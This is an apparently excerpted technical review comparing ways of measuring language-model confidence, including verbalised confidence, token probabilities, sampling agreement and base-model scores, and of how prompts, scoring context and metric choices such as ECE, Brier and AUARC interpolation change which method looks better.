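- In the verbal format, the model picks a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". A survey of 123 people supplies the number for each phrase. In another version, the number is the phrase's accuracy on questions with known answers.

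They also tried asking for a short explanation before the guess, which did not noticeably improve calibration.

The questions were 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

Tian and colleagues report ECE for the raw confidences, then ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences with one number fitted on a fifth of the data. Their fourth metric, labelled AUC, is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the most confident answers against the share of answers included. A useless confidence score gets roughly the model's overall accuracy on this metric, not the 0.5 it would get on AUROC.

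### A baseline made from ten samples

Many of the chat models' interfaces did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the baseline by sampling ten responses and calculating the share that gave the most common answer. They call this score the "label probability". Matta and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment also measured agreement among samples.

Unlike a token score, this baseline counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, so different wordings don't lower the confidence. But with only ten samples, the estimate is noisy. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples is typically off by about 14 percentage points. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples for ChatGPT and saw no meaningful improvement, so noise is probably not the main reason for the baseline's poor results.

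Two other details put the baseline at a disadvantage. For the Claude models, the default settings restricted sampling to the most likely tokens, which together made up 70% of the probability. This removes rare answers and exaggerates the share of the most common one. Temperature scaling also cannot help when all ten samples agree, because it raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1, which leaves a confidence of 1 unchanged.

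The comparison also does not meet Kim and Kang's condition, because the two scores can belong to different answers. The baseline score is for the most common of ten answers, while the verbalised confidence is for the guess given in the same reply.

### What the baseline's defeat proves

The table gives results for two of the five models. ECE is for the raw confidences, and the Brier score is after temperature scaling.

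| | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: Brier | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: Brier | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: ten samples | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.256 | 0.223 | 0.451 | 0.345 |
| ChatGPT: verbalised, one guess | 0.068 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.214 | 0.389 | 0.322 |
| ChatGPT: verbalised, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.144 | 0.065 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4: ten samples | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.219 | 0.186 | 0.445 | 0.362 |
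| GPT-4: verbalised, one guess | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.165 | 0.350 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4: verbalised, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.185 | 0.198 | 0.245 |

The paper's main result is that verbalised confidence often halves the baseline's ECE. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, this reduction depends on asking for several guesses. With a single guess, ECE on SciQ falls by less than a tenth for both models. The two-stage format can do worse than the baseline, as it did with one guess on SciQ, where ChatGPT's ECE was 0.340.

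Verbalised confidence has a smaller advantage on Brier score, and sometimes none. On TriviaQA, one-guess verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than the baseline for all five models but a higher (worse) Brier score for four of them. For Claude 1, ECE was 0.049 with verbalised confidence and 0.074 with the baseline, while the Brier scores were 0.160 and 0.117. The sampled baseline was overconfident there, but after rescaling it was more useful than verbalised confidence.

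TruthfulQA has the largest gains in Brier score, and it is also where a constant-confidence baseline would have been most informative. Reporting a confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any test. All three ChatGPT scores in the table are worse than that, so verbalised confidence beat the token-probability baseline but not the constant. GPT-4's verbalised confidence did beat 0.25, and by a clear margin with one guess. Whether it also beat a constant set to the base rate depends on GPT-4's accuracy, which the paper's tables omit.

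Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a constant predictor can have a perfect ECE, so they also report other metrics, but their tables do not include such a predictor.

### Why post-training distorts probabilities

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question give answer A and 30% give answer B. A model that assigns probability p to A has an average loss of

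−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.7. Like the Brier score, this loss is proper. (The frequency in text is not always the probability of being right. On a common misconception, most texts may be wrong.)

Now suppose a later stage of training gives the model one point for each right answer, and A has a 70% chance of being right. The expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

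which keeps rising until p = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, and the token score for A is then 100% although A is right only 70% of the time. Developers usually limit how far post-training can move a model from its pretrained state, so the probabilities don't normally go all the way, but the reward pushes them in that direction.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about pretraining from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Their confidence score is again agreement among samples, here 50 per question, and a model is semantically calibrated if this score matches its accuracy. Pretraining doesn't directly optimize for this calibration, but they argue that it should often emerge anyway.

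Suppose a base model (one with pretraining only) is 70% confident in its main answer on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its pretraining loss by making every wording of the main answer a little less likely on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn, an assumption with only partial theoretical support. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

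More than 650 experiments tested the prediction on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, including the smallest. Many post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Imitation training uses the same proper loss as pretraining, unlike preference optimisation.

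Other evidence suggests that imitation can harm calibration too. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of the open model OLMo 2's average token probability on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training. It was already 0.163 after imitation, then rose to 0.196 after preference optimisation and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. The two papers' results may be compatible, because a proper loss encourages calibration on the training examples, which may look little like trivia questions. The papers also use different scores, one based on the meanings of sampled answers and the other on the tokens of a single answer.

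### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

Tan and colleagues use the difference between base and chat models to correct the token score. After the chat model writes an answer, they feed the question and answer to the corresponding base model and average the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. This takes one extra pass through the base model and needs no answers marked right or wrong. A version that needs less compute learns to convert the chat model's internal states into approximations of the base model's, so the base model doesn't have to process the text.

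They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five question sets, which makes 15 combinations. The averages and counts below are calculated from their results.

| | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Combinations with a Brier score above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's token score | 0.370 | 0.354 | 12 of 15 |
| P(True) | 0.370 | 0.370 | 13 of 15 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.287 | 0.312 | 13 of 15 |
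| Base model's token score | 0.164 | 0.223 | 5 of 15 |

The base model's ECE was on average 42.9% lower than that of verbalised confidence, the best unsupervised alternative. The cheaper version reduced ECE by 35.3%.

Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than the chat model's token score in 13 of the 15 combinations, but a higher ECE than the base model's token score in 14. Someone who made only the first comparison could conclude that asking a model for its confidence is better than reading its token probabilities. The second comparison suggests that post-training made the chat model's token probabilities less well calibrated. Verbalised confidence was also worse than a constant confidence of 0.5 in 13 combinations.

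The base model's score is sometimes poor too. It did worse than a constant 0.5 in five combinations, and its ECE was often above 0.2 on the harder question sets. A researcher also needs access to the base model, which rules out most commercial chat models.

### Bad levels, useful rankings

A token score can have the wrong level and still rank answers well. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to use a scaling temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. With only two options, that would turn a raw 99% into about 75%. The correction is large, but it leaves the order of two-option confidences unchanged. (Fitting it requires marked answers.)

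*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) directly compared how well token scores and verbalised confidence rank answers. The four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and were asked for their confidence in a separate prompt. The rescaled token score had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose among phrases, and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave numbers.

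Kumaran also tested whether verbalised confidence adds to the token score by using both to predict correctness in regressions. The token score alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the variation that the predictors explained together. The median unique contribution of the verbal measures was about 2%. The verbal measures were much better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. Kumaran concludes that verbalised confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

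Multiple choice favours the token score because an option letter has no paraphrases. But the result shows that a badly calibrated baseline can still be hard to beat on AUROC, and that much of verbalised confidence's advantage in ECE may come from reporting lower numbers.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, so the answer's token probability depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model is mostly copying when it writes the final answer, and it gives the token C a probability near 1.

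The probability that a model will give a certain answer to a question is a sum over all the reasoning it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The answer's token probability is conditional on the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose six out of ten chains lead to C and four lead to B, and each chain makes its answer nearly certain. Every answer then has a token probability near 100%, although the model answers C only 60% of the time.

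In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered a comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities, but concluded that the token probabilities were biased because their prompts asked for reasoning first. They still published the comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and the token probabilities tended to be higher.

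Experiments on models that process both images and text suggest that the extra certainty has little to do with whether the answer is correct. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability of the final answer rose during reasoning at nearly the same rate for correct and incorrect answers. It was also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often.

A model can reach its final answer well before its reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that confidence in the final answer usually jumps instead of rising gradually. One Gemma 4 model often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

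One response is to look for uncertainty in the reasoning. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves out the final answer's tokens for this reason and computes confidence from the reasoning alone. This may also be why Ma and colleagues got better calibrated scores from the whole text than from the final answer.

Reasoning can also make models underconfident, as it did when Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason about mathematics and measured their confidence by sampling. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many chains of reasoning reached other answers, so its share was well below 100%. A model usually cannot predict its answer before it starts reasoning, so the argument for semantic calibration no longer applies.

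### Comparisons on reasoning models

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared the scores on nine open reasoning models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and five sets of mathematics and factual questions. They tested 36 of the 45 possible combinations of model and question set. To make the comparison fair to verbalised confidence, they tried ten prompts on some of the models and question sets and kept the best one.

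The last row of the table is calculated from the reported accuracies. It is the average of a(1 − a) over the 36 combinations, where a is the accuracy for each combination. This is the average score of a baseline that always gives a combination's base rate of correct answers as its confidence.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
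| Token score, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Constant at the base rate | 0 | 0.170 | 0.5 |

Whether verbalised confidence beats token probability depends on which tokens are scored. On all three metrics, it does better than the probability of the final answer's tokens but worse than that of the whole response. Predicting the base rate every time gives a better Brier score than any of these three confidence measures. Only agreement among samples beats that constant, with a Brier skill of about 0.27 on these averages.

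Zollo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Damani and colleagues, which found that for models trained with reinforcement learning, verbalised confidence was usually less reliable than token probabilities. Other results are more favourable to verbalised confidence. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death and state how likely the prediction was to fall within a given number of years of the truth. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. Memorisation may explain part of this difference, because more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed clear signs of familiarity with the official life tables behind the test. The result shows that reasoning models can state sensible confidences, but Michael and colleagues had no token probabilities for these models, so they could not test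 whether the stated confidences were better than a token score.

The base-model repair does not work for reasoning. Zollo and colleagues tried it on five Qwen3 models, with and without the reasoning included. With the reasoning included, the base models' probabilities had average AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. They suspect that long reasoning is too different from the text a base model has learned to predict.

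### What can replace the damaged baseline, and at what cost

There is still a good case for reporting the token score. It needs no second question, and it is a natural control, because a method that takes extra effort ought to improve on information the model has already produced. It also leaves researchers less room to search for a flattering prompt. ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ ranged from 0.065 to 0.340 across the ways of asking for a number that Tian and colleagues tried. (The token score is not free of such choices, since it changes with the text that comes before the answer.)

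The case against it is that a low token score may mean only that the model had several good ways to phrase the same claim, and that post-training and reasoning can make a high one meaningless. Each of the possible replacements solves some of these problems:

| | Separates the claim from its wording | Undoes the effect of post-training | Captures uncertainty about the reasoning | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
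| P(True) | Yes | No | Not reliably | One short prompt per answer |
| Summing over paraphrases | For the wordings included | No | No | One scoring pass per wording, and a judge of meaning |
| Sampling | Yes | No | Yes | Typically 10 to 100 full responses, and a way to match answers |
| Base model's token score | No | Largely, on short answers | No | One pass through the base model |

P(True) takes the least compute of the methods for handling differences in wording, because the verdict is a single token however the answer is phrased. But the verdict comes from the same post-trained model, so its probability can be badly calibrated too. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) had the same average ECE as the ordinary token score. Tian and colleagues estimated a version of P(True) by sampling, and for ChatGPT it had a higher ECE than the label probability on all three datasets. If the prompt includes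 the model's earlier reasoning, that reasoning may also determine the verdict.

The probability of a claim is the total probability of all the texts that express it, and summing over paraphrases follows this definition most directly. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1, the claim has a probability of at least 0.9. The sum is a lower bound because nobody can list every wording. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

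Sampling estimates the same total without a list of wordings or access to token probabilities. The model also reasons anew for each sample, so disagreement between chains of reasoning lowers the confidence, as it should. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, its estimated confidence will still be 100%, and post-training can make this more common. Precise estimates also require many samples. For an answer that the model gives 70% of the time, 100 samples still leave a typical error of about 0.05.

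Zollo and colleagues do the repeated sampling in advance. They collect pairs of responses to 400 practice questions and use them to train a small predictor of whether a second response would agree with the first. Each new question then needs only one response and no marked answers. The predictor's average ECE was 0.083, slightly better than that of 100 samples per question. But its Brier score was 0.162, much worse than the 0.125 from 100 samples and only a little better than the 0.170 from always predicting the base rate.

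## One answer, several token scores: how the prompt changes the comparison

Post-training permanently changes a model's token probabilities, but a researcher can also change them for a single answer by placing different text in front of it. Kim and Kang measured how much this affects the comparison between token probabilities and verbalised confidence. They used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. SciQ and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, but the prompts left out the options, so the models had to write short answers. Pairing each model with each of the four question sets gives 20 settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers in each.

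Each model answered every question with the one-stage prompt of Tian and colleagues, so the guess and its stated probability came in the same reply. Kim and Kang then fed each answer back to the model that had written it, with different text in front, and recalculated the token score. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed, so any change in the comparison must come from the token score.

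### Three scoring contexts for one answer

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Canberra". The three contexts differ in the instruction and in the label just before the answer.

| Scoring context | What the prompt contains | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The question, then "Answer:", with no instruction | At the very start of the model's reply |
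| Answer slot | The question, with no instruction | In the reply, after the label "Answer:" |
| Guess slot | The full confidence prompt, which asks for a guess "as short as possible" and its probability, then the question | In the reply, after the label "Guess:" |

Only the Guess slot matches the conditions under which the model wrote the answer. Averaged over the 20 settings, the scores were:

| | Mean token score | Token AUROC | Verbalised AUROC |
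|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The scores in the first two rows are probably low because a chat model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" starts with "The", so "Canberra" is an improbable first word however confident the model is in the answer. The token score therefore mostly reflects how unusual a one-word reply would be.

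Kim and Kang define the gap as the verbalised score's ECE or AUROC minus the token score's. In the bare context, the ECE gap had an average size of 0.304, and moving to the Guess slot changed it by 0.287 on average. The AUROC gap had an average size of 0.145 and changed by 0.189 on average. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC. The move reversed which score did better in 8 settings under each metric, counting only reversals that the intervals support. Counting all reversals gives 8 for ECE and 13 for AUROC.

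Every AUROC flip turns a win for verbalised confidence into a loss, because token AUROC was higher in the Guess slot in every setting and verbalised AUROC could not change. With the original prompt in place, token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better on average than verbalised confidence does, but in the bare context they do much worse.

### Why the ECE verdict depends on accuracy

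ECE is never smaller than the distance between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that distance if the score is too high in every bin or too low in every bin. This makes it possible to see roughly what happened. The models stated an average confidence of 0.91 for their right answers and 0.81 for their wrong ones, so take 0.86 as the overall mean. The table gives the distance from accuracy for three imaginary test sets:

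| Accuracy | Verbalised (0.86) | Token, bare (0.15) | Token, Guess slot (0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

On the hard test, the token score wins in both contexts, but in the bare context it does well only because it is always low and the model is usually wrong. On the easy test, verbalised confidence wins in both contexts because it is always high and the model is usually right. At 65% accuracy, verbalised confidence wins in the bare context, but the token score wins in the Guess slot. In this simplified picture, verbalised confidence beats the token score if accuracy is above the midpoint of their two means. The midpoint is about 0.50 in the bare context and 0.80 in the Guess slot, so the two contexts give different winners on any test set with accuracy between those values.

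Changing the context also makes the token score's ECE worse on the hard test and better on the other two. Such opposite shifts cancel in an average, so reporting only the mean would hide the effect of context. Kim and Kang's mean signed ECE gap went from +0.124 to +0.126, a small advantage for the token score both times, although the individual gaps moved by 0.287.

AUROC avoids this dependence because it measures how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Doubling the number of wrong answers of the same kind would not change that rate. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so its rise from 0.568 to 0.757 means that the context changed which answers got the higher scores.

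Recalibration therefore can't make the contexts equivalent. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression, which finds the best correction that never reverses the order of two scores, separately in each context. The corrected token scores had a Brier score of 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the Guess slot. Applying the Guess-slot correction to the bare context instead raised the bare context's Brier score by 0.124, to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. Anyone who calibrates token scores with marked answers and later rewrites the prompt may therefore do worse than if they had used a constant 0.5.

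### Which words in the prompt matter

The bare context and the Guess slot differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang changed the prompt one piece at a time. They paired each of four instructions with each of the two labels and scored the same answers in all eight versions. The table shows the token AUROC for each version. For comparison, verbalised confidence has an AUROC of 0.702.

| Instruction | Label "Answer:" | Label "Guess:" |
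|---|---|---|
| None, just the question | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Give only the answer, as short as possible | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short answer makes the biggest difference. It raises AUROC by 0.173 with the label "Answer:" and by 0.109 with "Guess:", and it helps for all five models. It is also enough to move the token score from clearly behind verbalised confidence to slightly ahead. Changing the label from "Answer:" to "Guess:" adds 0.062 when there is no instruction and 0.048 with the full confidence prompt, but makes almost no difference with the short-answer instruction. (The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, so these figures are not exact shares of the total.)

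With the label "Guess:", asking for a probability raises the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changes AUROC. The better ranking in the Guess slot therefore comes mainly from specifying the form of the answer rather than from asking for a probability.

Small wording changes seem to matter much less. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions of a prompt, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", all with an added instruction to be concise. The token score's standard deviation across the versions averaged about 0.06 on SciQ and 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Both experiments fit the idea that the token score depends strongly on whether the prompt determines the form of the answer, and only weakly on how it does so.

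### The other measurement choices

Context had the largest effect of the choices that Kim and Kang varied, but some of the others can also decide a comparison.

| Choice | Average change in the ECE gap |
|---|---|
| Scoring context: bare or Guess slot | 0.287 |
| Scored text: the model's answer or the reference answer | 0.054 (bare), 0.224 (Guess slot) |
| Correctness rule: lenient or exact match | 0.181 (bare), 0.005 (Guess slot) |
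| Token aggregation: geometric mean or first token only | 0.11 |
| ECE estimator | at most 0.027 |

(The aggregation figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, which covered three model families, each with a base and an instruction-tuned model.)

The correctness rule has such different effects in the two contexts because lower accuracy increases the error of scores that are too high and reduces the error of scores that are too low. Under exact match, an answer counts only if it equals a reference answer, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. Without TruthfulQA, where almost nothing matches exactly, accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.387 under this rule. Verbalised confidence was already too high, so its error grew by about 0.11. In the bare context, the token score was mostly too low, so its error shrank by nearly as much, and the gap between the two errors moved by almost twice the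 change in accuracy. In the Guess slot, both scores were too high, so both errors grew and the changes cancelled out in the gap.

AUROC depends on which answers are marked wrong, though not on how many. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of marking answers, and the ranking of the methods changed with the marking. One cause is answer length. Long answers have a lower product of token probabilities, and they also get lower marks under some rules based on word overlap with a short reference. A long but correct answer then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, which AUROC counts as a success for the confidence score. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence score under the overlap rules, but it ranked last when a language model marked the answers.

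Santilli and colleagues prove that errors in marking the answers only pull AUROC towards 0.5 if they are unrelated to the confidence score, but a bias that affects both the marking and the score can push AUROC either way. They recommend using a language model to mark the answers, because language models agreed best with human markers on 450 answers. They also warn against using the same model to mark the answers and supply the confidence scores.

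Some researchers score the reference answer instead of the model's own. This breaks Kim and Kang's rule that score and label must belong to the same answer. It also gives the token score an unfair advantage, because the reference comes from the answer key. If the model assigns the reference a low probability, it probably answered something else. In the Guess slot, reference answers had a mean token score of 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. Scoring the reference raised token AUROC in all three contexts.

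The choice of ECE estimator made almost no difference. The winner differed between the bare context and the Guess slot in the same number of settings with anything from 5 to 50 bins, and three estimators without fixed bins gave nearly the same result. The choice of context and token aggregation together matters more. Kim and Kang compared six versions of the token score, combining three contexts with two ways of aggregating tokens. In 17 of the 20 settings, whether the token score or verbalised confidence had the better AUROC depended on which version was used.

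Verbalised confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the model's reply and had it generate a probability for each. On TriviaQA, confidence was 0.15 higher for the main form of the reference answer than for an accepted alternative wording. Correct answers in the alternative wording got slightly lower confidence than plausible wrong answers from other models. The main comparison avoids this problem by using only answers that the model generated itself.

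### Where the effect is weaker or unknown

The shift was no smaller in larger models. Kim and Kang found average ECE shifts between 0.306 and 0.359 in Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and Ministral-3 with 14 billion. Asking for a percentage from 0 to 100 instead of a decimal made little difference.

The shifts were smaller for base models, at 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and token AUROC was higher in the Guess slot in only 9 of 20 settings. This fits the reply-style explanation, since these models had no chat training to teach them full-sentence replies. But the evidence is weak, because base models often did not follow the requested format, and only 12% of one model's answers were usable.

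With lettered options, the average ECE shift fell to 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. The winner by AUROC stayed the same in every setting. A letter leaves little room for different phrasings, but the prompts also differed less in this test, because the bare multiple-choice prompt already included an instruction to reply with one letter.

Multiple choice also allows a correction that open questions do not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw probability of the chosen letter and its share of the probability on all the option letters. If a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.10 on the other three letters together and 0.60 on words that would start a sentence, the raw score for A is 0.30 and the normalised score is 0.75. Dividing by the 0.40 on the four letters removes the effect of other ways to begin the reply. On open questions nobody can list all the alternative answers,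 so the instruction in the prompt has to keep probability off those other openings instead.

Kim and Kang did not test closed models, and they ran Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off. When a model reasons before answering, the scoring context includes that reasoning, which often pushes the probability of the final answer close to 1.

### Reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer

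Kim and Kang conclude that no scoring context is neutral, and ask researchers to report:

- whether the model rated its own answer or one that someone else supplied
- which text the token score belongs to
- how the token probabilities were combined
- what text came before the answer
- the ECE estimator, the way of extracting answers and the correctness rule

Published studies often omit some of these details. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies containing 15 comparisons of verbalised confidence with a probability-based score. Four of the 15 do not state the scoring context, including Lin and colleagues' comparison with the answer logit and Tian and colleagues' comparison with the label probability. As far as Kim and Kang could reconstruct, the score was computed under a prompt that did not mention confidence in nine comparisons and under one that did in six. They chose the studies from searches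 and earlier reading, so the counts do not describe the whole field. They do show that "better than token probabilities" can mean different things in different papers.

Kim and Kang advise reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer, which needs no extra computation and seems to rank answers best. They collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked only for a short answer. Token AUROC for these answers was 0.775 in that same prompt, 0.730 in the Guess slot and 0.573 in the bare context, while verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.708. A test of whether asking for a confidence improves on what the model has already produced should use the token score at its strongest, and the bare-context score is far too easy to beat.

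However, the original prompt inflates the scores of its own answers. The models chose the most probable token at every step, so their answers score high under that prompt by construction. Kim and Kang checked this on questions where the two prompts had led to different answers. In the Guess slot, the answer written there scored 0.318 higher than the other answer. In the bare context, which had produced neither answer, it scored 0.016 lower. Scores from the original prompt are therefore suitable for comparing AUROC but unreliable as literal probabilities. Scoring answers under their original prompts also doesn't make results comparable between papers, since every paper has its own prompt.

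Even when the context is the same, the two scores measure different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that a linear predictor explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence using the model's internal activity just before the answer, and about 75% using its activity just after. The paper's interference experiments also suggest that the model judges its answer only after writing it.

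The choice of context also doesn't determine whether either score beats a constant, but the averages above allow a rough check. Suppose a model is right half the time and states an average confidence of 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones. Its Brier score is then at least 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. For the token score in the Guess slot, with averages of 0.833 and 0.658, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.23, so that score may or may not beat the constant. Researchers who follow Kim and Kang's list would benefit from adding the base rate to it.

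### Ties: when a model states the same confidence again and again

Token scores vary continuously, whereas the confidence values that models state tend to be a few round numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), a study done for Amazon, examines the consequences. It tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four text-classification datasets: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the topics of questions, and one on how well products match a search. On SST-2, the simpler of the film-review tasks, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values for 872 sentences, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences.

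The study's main metric is AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw the curve, an evaluator rejects a growing share of the answers, starting with the least confident, and plots the accuracy of the rest. AUARC is high if wrong answers are rejected before correct ones. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of the answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. No confidence value lay between this cut-off and the next, which rejected 39.7% and left 98.7%. A user who needs at least 98% accuracy therefore has to reject another 16.1% of the answers to gain 0.8 percentage points.

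To compute the area, the evaluator has to decide what the curve does between two cut-offs. Linear interpolation draws a straight line, as if accuracy rose steadily. Stepwise interpolation keeps the lower accuracy until the next real cut-off. The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, depend heavily on this decision:

| | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of answers on the five most common values |
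|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Verbalised, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Verbalised, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token score | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Constant (calculated) | about 0.83 | about 0.65 | 100% |

Agreement among samples falls from first place to last of the five methods. The last row, which is not in the paper, helps to explain why. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when every answer has been rejected. A constant predictor can only keep or reject all answers together, so linear interpolation draws a single line from the model's accuracy a up to 1. The area under that line is (1 + a)/2, compared with a under stepwise interpolation. The average accuracy was about 0.65, judging by the AUARC of random confidences, so a constant predictor would have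 scored about 0.83 under linear interpolation, higher than every method in the table, despite having no information about which answers are correct.

The flawed version is common because researchers often compute AUARC with scikit-learn's *auc*, a general function in a popular Python library that joins the points with straight lines. The library's documentation for a related metric, *sklearn.metrics.average_precision_score*, warns that linear interpolation "can be too optimistic". AUROC does not have this problem. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models of where species live, explains that joining the points of the AUROC curve with straight lines gives the same result as the usual comparison of pairs. A constant confidence score therefore gets 0.5, as it should.

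Merdjanovska and colleagues call stepwise interpolation the correct choice for AUARC. It is correct for a user who can only set a cut-off, but it slightly understates performance for one willing to reject a random part of a tied group. Kim and Kang allow for this in a similar metric by putting tied answers in random order and taking the expected result. A constant confidence score still gains nothing, because a random selection of answers is on average as accurate as the whole set.

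The ties themselves can be broken with information that the model already has. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues take the expected value of each digit:

confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

For example, if the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with 0.3, and the second is 5 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2, the confidence is 87 + 4 = 91%. On SST-2, averaging over the digits in this way produced 630 different confidence values instead of eight. A user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Average AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, the best result for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

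Weighting hardly changed calibration, with an ECE of 0.235 before and 0.234 after. Confidences drawn at random between 0 and 1 had an ECE of 0.223, so the weighted scores were no better calibrated than random numbers. Finer values make it easier to choose a cut-off, but they do not correct overconfidence.

The formula is also an approximation, because the probabilities of the second digit depend on the first. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 90 and 85, for an average of 87.5. If it writes 90, the interface shows only the second-digit probabilities that follow a 9, and the formula gives 85. If it writes 85, the formula gives 90. *ConfTuner* avoids this by reading the probability of each whole number from 0 to 100, which works if each number is a single token.

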